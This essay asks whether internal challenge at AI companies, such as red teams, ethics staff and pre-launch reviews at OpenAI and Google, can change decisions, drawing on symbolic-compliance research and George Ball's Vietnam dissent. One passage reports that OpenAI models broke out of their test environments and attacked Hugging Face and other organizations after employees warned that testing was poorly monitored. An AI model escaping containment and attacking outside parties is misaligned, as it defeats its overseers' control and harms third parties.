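# Dissent Theater: Whether Internal Challenge at AI Companies Changes Decisions

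## What the charge of dissent theater says

AI companies ask employees and outsiders to challenge their plans before acting on them. These people attack a model to find its faults, advise on policy, or write risk assessments for executives to read before a launch. Critics of the industry accept that this work happens, but they say much of it cannot change anything because the leaders have already made up their minds.

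OpenAI's release of GPT-4 Omni, a model behind ChatGPT, is one example. In the spring of 2024, the company's leaders set a May launch date. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal carried, that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet that date. OpenAI had designed the protocol to prevent catastrophic harm. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party.

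An internal challenge mechanism is any body or procedure that a company sets up to question its own plans. Dissent theater is internal challenge that makes a decision look well tested but has no real chance of changing it. If a serious objection could have changed the decision, it was not theater, even if leaders rejected it and turned out to be wrong.

### Red teams, advisory councils and risk reviews

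A red team is a group that a company asks to attack or probe a system or plan to find its faults before others do. In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models internally for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, and to draw on independent experts for major public releases. The wording, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), leaves the design of the testing to the companies. In practice, a company's safety or security staff usually pick the testers, including the outside ones.

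A red team's findings support narrower conclusions than a launch announcement might suggest. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a technical report on red teaming for corporate boards, says a finding can show how good the evidence for an assumption is and under what conditions the assumption might fail, but cannot establish that something is safe or legal. The report also contrasts red teaming a strategy with keeping an ordinary risk register, which lists dangers within a strategy that management has already accepted. Testing a finished model is usually closer to keeping a register, because the testers look for ways to make the model misbehave and need not be asked whether the company should release it. Some critics have called the practice security theater.

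Executives usually appoint an advisory council of academics, clinicians or former officials from outside the company, and the council makes recommendations. Risk reviewers are more often employees. Their managers appoint them, and they report up a chain of command that may include the people who want the launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a different arrangement, long standard at listed firms and banks, in which internal auditors report directly to the board.

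### Advice and veto

An advisory body makes recommendations that the company is free to reject. A veto is the power to stop or delay a decision without the agreement of those who want it. A proposal in Fortune (2022) would give an AI review committee a veto by requiring its head to sign off on every AI project, much as a bank's chief risk officer does. The business school IMD's claim that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of outsiders is too absolute. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats whether a board's decisions should be binding as a design choice, like its membership and legal structure.

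Real reviews often mix the two powers. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance there, told the responsible innovation group that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias. The child safety score worked as a release gate, a review that a product must formally pass, while leaders could lower the fairness target when they were in a hurry.

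Reviewers can also lack even an advisory role, and find this out late. In March 2023, two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking the imminent release of Bard, Google's chatbot. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, as the report was titled in Communications Today). Gennai's explanation was that Google considered Bard an experiment, and that for experiments it did not want reviewers' opinions on whether to go ahead. If that was the rule, the two reviewers could list dangers but not advise against the launch.

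### Three claims that need different evidence

People who call a review "theater" usually mean three things at once: the company had already made the decision, the objection had no effect on it, and the company used the existence of the review to justify the decision. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

To show that the decision came first, a critic needs dates and, ideally, messages. A launch date alone proves little, since every company plans its launches and plans slip. It matters more whether anyone could have moved the date. On this point the most telling recent account is a New York Times story from September 2026, reprinted as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives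 replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The company added no security protocols, the workers said. Here the schedule was the stated reason for turning the objection down, which is much stronger evidence than a party invitation. (The employees were objecting to how OpenAI ran the tests, though, and not to the release itself.)

Whether an objection had any effect is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing the plan before the review with the plan after it. Google said that it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the objectors changed the form of the launch even though they failed to stop it. But employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided to call new products "experiments" by the previous December, about three months before the two reviewers submitted their evaluation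 of Bard, in the hope that the public would forgive the products' shortcomings. The label therefore cannot have been a response to the reviewers, though the guardrails and disclaimers might have been. Only earlier drafts of the launch plan could show which of those were added after the evaluation. Google's internal objectors had succeeded before. In 2020 the company judged a similar chatbot, Meena, too risky to release, according to three people with knowledge of the process.

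The claim about justification is the easiest to document because launch posts, statements to reporters and testimony are public. The Carnegie Council's entry on ethics washing quotes Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who describe companies and others creating an "illusory sense" that someone is dealing with the ethical issues, in order to justify pressing forward. After the Bard launch, a Google spokesman said the company used its AI principles and "internal governance structures" to share its advances responsibly.

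On its own, however, this is hardly an accusation, because a company that ran a thorough review is entitled to mention it. Citing a review becomes misleading when the review came too late or could not affect the outcome. A late and powerless review that nobody cites wastes the reviewers' time, but it isn't theater, because theater needs an audience. That audience can be the public, a board of directors, or the company's own worried staff.

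### Why the charge does not require bad faith

All three claims can be true without anyone lying. Reviewers can work carefully on a question that others have already decided without telling them. Executives can sincerely believe both that they are open to objections and that delay would be a disaster. In an internal email from early 2023, quoted in the Communications Today report, Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace wrote that stopping to worry about problems the company could fix afterwards would be an "absolutely fatal error." He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the lead is sometimes a matter of weeks. Someone who holds that view will sincerely consider almost any objection too small to justify waiting.

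The structure of companies also limits how much internal challenge can change decisions. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) examined people trying to put AI ethics into practice inside technology firms. Colleagues mostly welcomed their goals, but these workers struggled to get their issues prioritized because power in the firms centered on launching new products. The study describes this as a case of decoupling, the gap between an organization's formal policies and its daily practice.

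According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), ethics staff who lack authority over products make headway by presenting their concerns as preparation for regulation or as quality assurance. This complicates the charge, since these reviewers do change products. But a concern that is neither a legal risk nor a defect has little chance, so staff may stop raising it. A company could then point to an accurate record of objections it accepted, though the record would omit the concerns that staff had learned not to raise. Ethics employees at Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that speaking up had become futile. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, argues that research on ethics washing overlooks internal dynamics of this kind, which weaken ethical considerations during development.

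### Other explanations of an override

An override is a decision to go ahead against the recommendation of a challenge mechanism. It may mean that the review was theater, or that the leaders weighed the objection and disagreed. Leaders are responsible for making that judgment, and if a company followed every recommendation to stop, its reviewers would be making it instead.

Google's account of Bard takes this form. Gennai said that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate. The people who spoke to the Times said that she had also played down the severity of the risks, while Gennai said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions. Both versions agree that reviewers wrote an evaluation, Gennai changed it, and a more senior group decided. The charge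 depends on whether that group knew that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, because leaders cannot weigh an objection that never reached them, however carefully they study a list of risks. Gennai's published statements do not settle whether the group knew.

Another possibility is that the team fixed the problem before the review. Engineers who know what reviewers will object to may change the product in advance, so the review finds nothing. This explains a clean record better than it explains an override, because reviewers who still object either saw an old version or were not satisfied with the fix. But if teams do this, a review with no recorded victories could be useless or could be working very well. An outsider cannot tell which from the number of victories, but might be able to from drafts and change logs.

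Later events are also a poor guide. Months after the two employees' emails, OpenAI's models did break out of their test environments, and they attacked the start-up Hugging Face and other organizations. That makes the warning look right, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone considered it at the time.

### Ethics washing

The charge of dissent theater is related to an older, broader charge of ethics washing. That phrase, modeled on greenwashing, entered debates about AI policy in 2018 and 2019. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner criticized the use of ethics as a soft substitute for law. In one of his examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company acted, but declined any responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of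 1.6 million people was transferred without a legal basis.

The phrase spread in April 2019, when the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote them, described the result in an op-ed as a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject (excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Expert commentary*). Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some of the drafting, shared his disappointment (*The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Metzinger later accused technology firms of funding academic ethics research to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation (Times Higher Education, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, 2019).

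That is an accusation about motives, and many definitions still include a motive. The Carnegie Council defines ethics washing as feigning ethical consideration in order to look better. Harcourt, in *Expert Comment*, likens it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) instead define it by behavior, as signaling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in line with the signal. They consider it legitimate to talk about intentions, but they want outsiders to be able to assess a company, and outsiders can observe what a company does but not what its executives privately intend. For the same reason, they judge an ethics office by its power within the organization, not by the sincerity of its members.

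The behavioral definition has two drawbacks. It leaves open how much alignment is sufficient, which a company and its critics are likely to dispute. It also excludes a firm that behaves badly but never advertises any ethics. Still, the definition suits dissent theater, where sincere people can produce the same result as cynical ones.

Critics can overuse the label. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that "ethics bashing" had grown alongside the condemnation of ethics washing. Ethics bashing trivializes ethics by equating it with things like ethics boards and self-governance schemes. It rests on three misunderstandings: that ethics is a communications strategy or a cover for bad conduct, that it competes with political representation and organizing, and that moral philosophy is detached academic talk about problems that need practical answers. Bietti instead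 treats ethics as a mode of inquiry that people can apply to any practice, including a company's ethics board.

This is a defense of moral philosophy, not of corporate review bodies, so it is no excuse for companies. But the same worry applies to people who work inside them. Wagner conceded that his criticism did not do justice to many who think hard about ethical frameworks for technology, and Harcourt objects to the assumption that ethics must always oppose AI. If critics call every non-binding review theater, they treat reviewers who recommend stopping a launch the same as those who would approve anything, and a company that consults nobody escapes the criticism.

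## What research on symbolic compliance found

Sociologists developed the idea of decoupling in the 1970s, mostly by thinking about schools and hospitals. A related idea, symbolic compliance, means adopting the visible structures that a rule or expectation calls for without changing what the organization does. Most of the evidence concerns job discrimination and air pollution, not software, but it still bears on dissent theater because it explains how review bodies can be common, respected and full of sincere people yet have little effect. Some studies also measure what happens when outsiders take such bodies at face value.

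### Why organizations keep structures that do not guide their work

Researchers who studied organizations up close repeatedly found that staff often broke the rules, many decisions were never carried out, and inspection was too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the standard theory, which went back to Max Weber and held that firms and agencies set up departments, written rules and reporting lines because these are the best way to coordinate complicated work. If formal structure did so little to coordinate work, it was hard to explain why modern societies kept producing more of it.

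Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that forces outside the organization (laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence) create a shared picture of what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety office. They call such features myths because people assume that a safety office, for example, is the right thing to have, whether or not anyone has checked that it makes the place safer. The term doesn't imply that the features are useless.

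An organization that adopts the expected parts gains legitimacy, which brings money, trust and a better chance of survival. One that lacks them looks negligent and may face higher insurance premiums and legal liability. One of the paper's examples resembles an AI company's risk report. Firms employ economists whose analyses help justify plans to investors, even if nobody reads, understands or believes them. If a plan fails, managers can use the same analyses to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

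The expected structure often gets in the way of the work, because general rules fit particular situations badly and different audiences want incompatible things. An organization that refused the structure would lose support. If it followed the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, they would soon be disillusioned with how badly it coped. Admitting that the structure is for show, or promising to reform it later, would concede that the present arrangements are no good.

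Organizations therefore decouple, which means they keep the formal structure but do the work separately from it. Managers delegate activities to professionals and do not watch them closely. They choose goals that are hard to fail, so hospitals "treat, not cure, patients," as the paper puts it. They avoid collecting data on results, or make the data hard to see. Staff coordinate the actual work among themselves, sometimes against the rules.

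This arrangement depends on everyone assuming that everyone else is doing their job, which Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence. Inspection violates that logic by suggesting that people might not be competent or honest, so organizations of this kind keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also tend to accept credentials and stated goals without examining the work itself, since that is easier and more stable than policing it. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence is "in no way fraudulent," which gives some theoretical support to the point that a company can put on dissent theater without anyone lying.

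Meyer and Rowan expected ceremonial compliance mainly in organizations whose output is hard to appraise. Appearances protect a carmaker less well than a school, because buyers can inspect a car in ways that nobody can inspect a high school graduate. Meyer and Rowan grouped research and development units with schools. An AI company seems to produce both kinds of output. Its customers find out quickly whether a model writes good code, so competition pushes the company to do that work well. But they cannot find out whether a safety review lowered the chance of a rare disaster, so the theory would predict ceremony there.

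The theory also predicts that organizations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but quite different practices. If that is right, an outsider learns very little about two AI companies from the fact that both have a red team.

The 1977 paper contains no data, though. It argues from examples and closes by suggesting studies, such as a test of whether banks lend more to firms that attach economic projections to their plans. It can't show that any particular office is decoupled, so a critic who cites it against an AI company is offering a hypothesis that still needs evidence from that company.

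Bromley and Powell (2012) later divided the original idea into two cases. In the first, staff ignore a policy. In the second, they carry it out, but it has little connection to the intended result. They argue that demands for transparency have made ignoring a policy riskier, because the public now sees it as a moral failure. Carrying out a policy to no effect is more common where results are hard to measure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* applies their work to technology firms. An AI company that promised a safety test and never ran it would be ignoring its policy. If staff ran the test, wrote it up and filed it, but the launch would have gone ahead whatever the test found, the company would be following its policy to no effect. Dissent theater usually takes this second form, which a log of completed reviews would not reveal.

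### How courts came to accept structures as proof

Meyer and Rowan assumed that outsiders accept appearances. The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman and several colleagues examined whether this was true of federal judges, whose job is to weigh evidence.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes banned discrimination at work, but they were vague and did not explicitly require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which became normal over the following decades. Employment lawyers reassured clients that these structures would protect them from liability, then made the same argument to judges. Most federal judges had held leadership roles in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so the argument probably sounded natural to them. Edelman calls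 this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates develop their own idea of compliance and the courts gradually adopt it.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They sorted a legal database's opinions by date and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how the judges treated 45 types of organizational structure, from grievance procedures to employee handbooks.

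The study counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated it as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Cases with even a minimal examination were not counted as deference, so the counts are on the low side.

Two cases show how differently courts have treated employers' rules and procedures. In 1984 an appeals court ruled against a man who had lost his job at a Michigan hospital in what the hospital called a reduction in force. The court held it against him that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. It also did not question whether the reduction was real, although he was the only person to lose his job. In a 1986 case, a power company said it had refused to promote a woman because her husband worked there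 and it had a rule against nepotism. The court read the rule, checked how the company had used it, and ruled for her. The company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there and had never mentioned it to her until she complained, and her promotion would not have broken it anyway.

Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, it appeared in 20 to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found none before 1980 and almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory required them to judge something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent. Outsiders have the same problem when they try to judge whether executives took a safety objection seriously, because they can easily find the organization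 chart but cannot observe the executives' reasoning.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, checked who won in the same opinions. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of them. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while the others stay fixed. For each structure that a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds, compared with about 70% for each structure that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped an employer in court nearly as much as one that a judge had examined and approved. Judges also deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

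These numbers do not establish that deference caused the rulings. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the grievance procedure to make the decision look better, just as a company might decide to launch and then mention its safety review. Krieger and colleagues looked for signs of this. If conservative judges were using the procedure as an excuse, controlling for the judges' politics should have shrunk the effect, but it did not. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who were otherwise friendlier to employees. It also persisted in comparisons between opinions by the same judge.

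The researchers' other check used rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial. In these rulings, the judge may not draw inferences against the employee, and treating an unexamined policy as evidence of fairness is such an inference. A judge consciously building a justification would have good reason to avoid it, since a higher court could reverse the decision. Yet in 450 rulings of this type, all in cases alleging intentional discrimination, deference was associated with employer victories about as strongly as in the whole sample. The researchers suspect that many judges did not notice they were making an inference.

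That makes deliberate cover less likely as a complete explanation, but Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't settle which came first. Experiments by Kaiser and colleagues (2013) lend them some support. Participants read descriptions of hypothetical companies, and diversity programs led white and male participants to see a company as fair to women and minorities, even when the description included facts showing that it had disadvantaged those groups. The participants were not judges deciding a case, but an experiment can show that the programs themselves changed people's impressions, which court opinions cannot.

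The court research gives a company's critics reason to worry about its audience. If judges often accepted a procedure without looking into it, even with evidence in front of them and a losing party eager to point out the flaws, then journalists, customers and legislators who read about a safety council in a launch post will probably do the same. Krieger and colleagues add that the direction of cause hardly matters for what happens next, because once employers see firms with untested policies winning, they have less reason to find out whether their own policies work.

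### Accountability for results

The coders in the court studies recorded whether a judge had examined a policy, not whether it worked, and some of the unexamined policies may have been excellent. Researchers have to look at workplaces to learn which structures change anything.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) examined which measures helped bring more women and minorities into management. According to the summary by Krieger and colleagues, the structures that worked had tangible goals for which someone would hold the organization accountable. One example is an agreement with the federal office that oversees government contractors, with targets and timetables for hiring or promotion. Many of the most common measures, including diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs, did little, and some may have harmed minority groups.

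Employers choose their own measures to some extent, and those that accept targets may already be more willing to promote women, so any comparison has to separate the effect of the target from that willingness. The result also applies to AI only to a limited extent, because a company can't count the disasters its safety reviews prevented the way an employer can count its managers every year. The nearest equivalent would be accountability for something visible, such as whether a named executive had answered each objection before the launch. Still, the finding gives a reason to doubt that popular measures are effective ones. Measures that nobody is accountable for are easy to adopt, which may be part of why they are so common.

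Krieger and colleagues also describe a more familiar weakness, found in earlier research on equal opportunity offices. Companies created the offices and appointed managers to run them, but gave them no real authority to change how the organization behaved.

### Ethics staff inside technology firms

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reported much the same thing in technology companies in the early 2020s. The study drew on interviews with 25 of the more than 150 people contacted. Most of the 25 were current or former ethics workers, and four were machine learning staff with other duties. Many of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

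The ethics workers generally could not require teams to undergo a review or to make changes afterward. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff had to persuade them. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for the ethics team if it was getting in the way of a launch. The researchers also interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said he had not needed to, because launches already had their own reviews and metrics, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed." Academics had repeatedly criticized that company for racial bias in its algorithms. The case is a clear example of what Meyer and Rowan meant by a logic of confidence.

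The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is far too small and informal to generalize from, but it suggests that a team can be prominent in a company's public statements and almost unknown to the people whose products it is meant to question.

Timing was a separate problem. Teams often came to the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before they planned to deploy it. A serious objection then left the team rushing to fix the problem before the deadline, if it could be fixed at all. Staff who joined at the design stage had better experiences because their suggestions could still shape the product. Several participants mentioned problems where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature. A team seems unlikely to accept that advice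 in the last weeks before a launch.

Companies also demanded evidence that objectors could seldom supply. An intern at a firm that made its money from user engagement had to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the firm carried on as before. Ethics staff could therefore object freely, even with the company's encouragement, and still lose nearly every time because the burden of proof was on them.

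When ethics staff showed engineers tools for measuring how well a model worked for different groups, some engineers asked what score they had to reach, and whether it was 80% or 85%. (Jen Gennai mentioned the same figures at Google as perhaps good enough on fairness for a launch.) The staff often had no answer, since neither the law nor research supplied one. A threshold would have given the staff something to enforce, and it would also have told the engineers when they could stop.

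Ethics staff lacked authority, so they relied on personal relationships, which companies kept disrupting. Because of reorganizations, one intern had three bosses in three months. If a product team changed its plans because one manager trusted one ethics worker, the change may not last after either person transfers.

Objecting could also be risky. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a problem close to a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He said ethics workers often were not senior enough to tell a team to cancel.

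A few participants described a stronger system. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to review and approve any product classified as a "sensitive use." Participants mostly liked this system. It resembles a release gate placed early enough to be useful, though the study does not report how often such a committee rejected a product.

Interviews like these are good at showing how a reviewer loses influence, but they can't show how often it happens. The people who talked may have had more grievances than those who stayed silent, or the silent ones may have had worse stories that their contracts prevented them from telling. The interviewees also couldn't know what their companies would have launched without them. The study includes a figure from a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in which 80% of people who audit algorithms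 said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure doesn't show how often recommendations are rejected, because it would include an auditor who had only one rejected out of fifty.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* examined how staff with so little power get anything done, drawing on interviews with 26 people in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. These staff presented their concerns as matters of regulation or product quality. They also tried to make their work less dependent on personal favors by writing steps into the release process, standardizing the documentation, and building tools that engineers could understand and reuse. The study also cites research by Deng and colleagues (2023) on what they call piggybacking, in which ethics staff add a checklist to an existing review, such as the privacy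 review. This seems shrewd for people without a veto, since it attaches their questions to a process that product teams already accept.

These efforts often succeeded in spreading the practices, but the study still found significant decoupling between the practices and the direction of the products. The staff depended on leaders' support, and their aims conflicted with the product teams' deadlines. They also found it hard to communicate speculative harms. This should be even harder for people who work on catastrophic risks, because a reviewer can show an engineer a model's biased outputs, while the disaster a safety team fears may never have happened.

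Both studies describe an earlier period, and the people they studied worked largely on fairness and related questions at large product companies, not on testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Several AI developers have since published safety policies that include a formal review before release, so the complaint that no procedure exists is out of date for those companies. The complaint about a lack of power may still apply, because a company can write a review into its policy without letting the reviewers stop a release.

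### When symbolic structures gain force

Not all of this research is pessimistic. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society badly. They thought people who publicly commit to a structure also commit to making things work behind the scenes, which might make the organization more effective in the long run.

Hiring is one way an ethics office created for show could end up changing decisions. The company still has to staff the office, and some of the people it hires will take the job description seriously. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* calls such workers ethics entrepreneurs. They look for allies and learn which engineer has influence on a team. Sometimes they get the product changed, even if whoever approved the office never expected it to matter. But whether a team fixed a problem depended heavily on who was on it and whether they cared.

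Many of the interviewees hoped that AI ethics would follow the path of computer security and privacy, where formal checks before a launch were already more established. *Minimum Viable Ethics* reviews the research on those fields, which is more mixed. Poller and colleagues (2017) described how formal structures and daily routines in security work can influence each other until an organization changes permanently. On privacy, scholars disagree. Bamberger and Mulligan (2015) found privacy officers creating new norms inside their companies, with internal audits and engineering teams of their own. Waldman argued that companies constrain privacy officers so tightly that their work ends up serving corporate surveillance, with extensive documentation replacing protection.

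That disagreement is partly about how to judge privacy work. Bamberger and Mulligan found evidence that it became a real function with staff and routines, while Waldman asks whether users ended up with more privacy. A safety review could likewise become permanent and well funded without becoming more likely to stop a launch.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) has the most direct evidence on when a symbolic commitment turns into practice. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to test whether those that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat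 of sanctions.

Short and Toffel argue that surveillance helps and threats do not because enforcement can either support or undermine an organization's own sense that it ought to comply. A manager who commits in order to end a threat has achieved that goal once the threat is gone, while one who commits freely and knows that inspectors will be back has reasons to continue. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not assign facilities to surveillance or threats at random. Regulators have reasons for choosing whom to watch and whom to threaten, and facilities facing sanctions may differ from others in ways that also make them less likely to improve.

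If the pattern holds for AI companies, the 2023 commitments to the White House had the advantage of being voluntary but were weakened because no federal agency was routinely inspecting AI models to see whether the companies kept them. The finding about competitors may also matter, because executives often defend a fast launch by pointing to rivals. Surveillance of the whole industry would weaken that excuse, which one company's internal review cannot do.

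Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They concluded that self-regulation can usefully supplement conventional enforcement but cannot replace it, especially as a way to reform the organizations with the worst histories.

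## George Ball and the appointed dissenter

An organization can also give one person the job of objecting. The best-known example is George Ball, who was under secretary of state, the second-ranking post in the State Department, while President Lyndon Johnson took the United States into full-scale war in Vietnam. Ball argued against escalation from inside the government until he left in September 1966. Johnson called him his devil's advocate, after the official the Catholic Church once appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood. Ball could write to the president and speak in meetings, but he had no power to stop anything, and the secretaries of state and defense outranked him.

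### What Ball argued and what Johnson did

In August 1964, after reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, Congress passed a resolution giving Johnson broad authority to use force. Ball did not oppose it, but after it passed he feared that Johnson would come under pressure to use it. In *Interview I*, an oral history for Johnson's presidential library, Ball (1971) described getting up at three or four in the morning that autumn to dictate a memo at home because he could not use his staff. The memo was about 75 pages long and challenged every assumption behind the war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records, it set out four options: carry on as before, take over the war, bomb North Vietnam, or work for a political settlement.

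On October 5 Ball sent his paper to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Ball said McNamara treated it "like a poisonous snake" and was horrified that anyone would put such things in writing. The four men discussed it, but Ball persuaded none of the other three. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, then wrote a 42-page paper that did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. Formal discussion of the two papers began only on November 7.

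William Bundy later wrote that Johnson had asked Ball for the memo on October 3, which would make Ball an appointed critic from the start. But neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book records a meeting that day. Bundy's account is also hard to reconcile with Ball's recollection that he had begun writing in September and that Johnson, when he finally read the memo, asked why he had not seen it before.

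Johnson read Ball's memo in January 1965, because Ball had held it back during the election campaign. He called a long meeting and questioned Ball about particular pages without looking at the text, while the other advisers attacked the memo. After that, Ball wrote to him every few weeks to oppose whatever escalation was under discussion. Two or three times, Johnson ended a meeting by announcing that Ball was right and refusing the proposal. Ball said the administration went ahead with it a couple of weeks later anyway, because "events moved on and pressures built up."

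Ball also chose which arguments to have. In a television interview, Ball (1981) said that when guerrillas attacked Americans at Pleiku in February 1965, he thought he could no longer prevent the bombing of the North. He argued only for waiting until the Soviet premier, who was visiting Hanoi, had left. McNamara answered that Ball was just trying to stop the bombing altogether, which Ball admitted was true, and the bombing went ahead.

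In July Ball proposed a compromise settlement before the United States committed substantial forces to combat. In his memo, which Teaching American History reproduces as *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, he argued that his colleagues greatly exaggerated the harm a settlement would do. By the end of the year, there were almost 200,000 American troops in Vietnam. In a later *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, Ball warned that resuming the bombing after a pause could bring war with China. Once Johnson made a decision, though, Ball declared his support and never asked him to reopen it, because he believed he would lose his influence over the next one if he did.

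### How an organization domesticates dissent

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and had growing doubts about the war. In his Atlantic essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the doubters. He argued that the government had neutralized them by making them feel at home, which he called the "domestication of dissenters."

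Domesticating a dissenter works because it suits both sides. The dissenter wants to stay in the group, and the others want a clear conscience. So the group gives the dissenter a recognized place and asks for the opposing case whenever it is about to take another step. According to Thomson, Ball argued against escalation and felt he had fought for what was right, while his colleagues felt they had given the case for restraint a full hearing. Nobody had to quarrel for long, and the escalation continued. Unlike the staff of a decoupled office, a domesticated dissenter can be in the room when leaders make the decision.

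Thomson thought a second pressure kept people from objecting too hard. An official's most valuable possession was a reputation for effectiveness, and anyone who fought every decision would lose it. It therefore always seemed wiser to give way on the present issue and save one's influence for a later one. Resigning meant giving up even a small chance of preventing something bad. Ball's refusal to reopen decisions fits this description closely, and so does his reason for not resigning. He told the television interviewer that he was the only person sounding an alarm, and that if he had left, the White House would have said it had been about to fire him for incompetence.

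The administration also had its doubters do public relations work, because it thought they could best soothe other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a longstanding skeptic, spent three quarters of his working days answering critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergy and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

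Thomson was partly guessing. He wrote "I assume" when he said that Ball felt good, and he conceded that things might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. He also blamed the advisers for the choices they gave Johnson. In the summer of 1964 the president asked for as wide a range of options as possible, but his advisers united behind bombing and offered only two phony alternatives. Ball's October memo set out a serious version of the missing option, a political settlement, but Ball himself chose not to press it on Johnson until January.

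### Whether the hearing was a sham

Ball rejected the idea that Johnson had co-opted him, and his own testimony is the best evidence against it. Johnson would hardly have needed to know what was on page 14 if he had only wanted to look open-minded. Ball had an obvious interest in saying that he mattered, but he also said plainly that he had failed and had at most slowed the escalation.

Some historians of the war would not be surprised that Johnson listened carefully to Ball and then rejected his advice. Working from declassified documents, Gelb and Betts (1979) argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* that policymakers knew the costs of both action and inaction, contrary to the common view that the United States had stumbled into a quagmire. Ball's memos fit that account, since he warned Johnson in one of them that even 500,000 troops would not win. Johnson had other reasons to continue the war.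 Ball thought that Johnson wanted to get out but could not see how, and that he was determined not to be the first president to lose a war. *No Good Choices*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, attributes his decisions mainly to his passion for his domestic program.

So losing the argument does not make Ball's role theater. Johnson's two or three refusals suggest that an objection had some chance of changing a decision, though the changes lasted only weeks. But Ball could not shift the burden of proof. Whenever he said that nobody had shown a proposal would work, McNamara asked what he would do instead, and his only answer was to cut losses and leave, which the others had already ruled out. Ball was in much the same position as the ethics workers in technology companies who had to prove that a delay was worthwhile.

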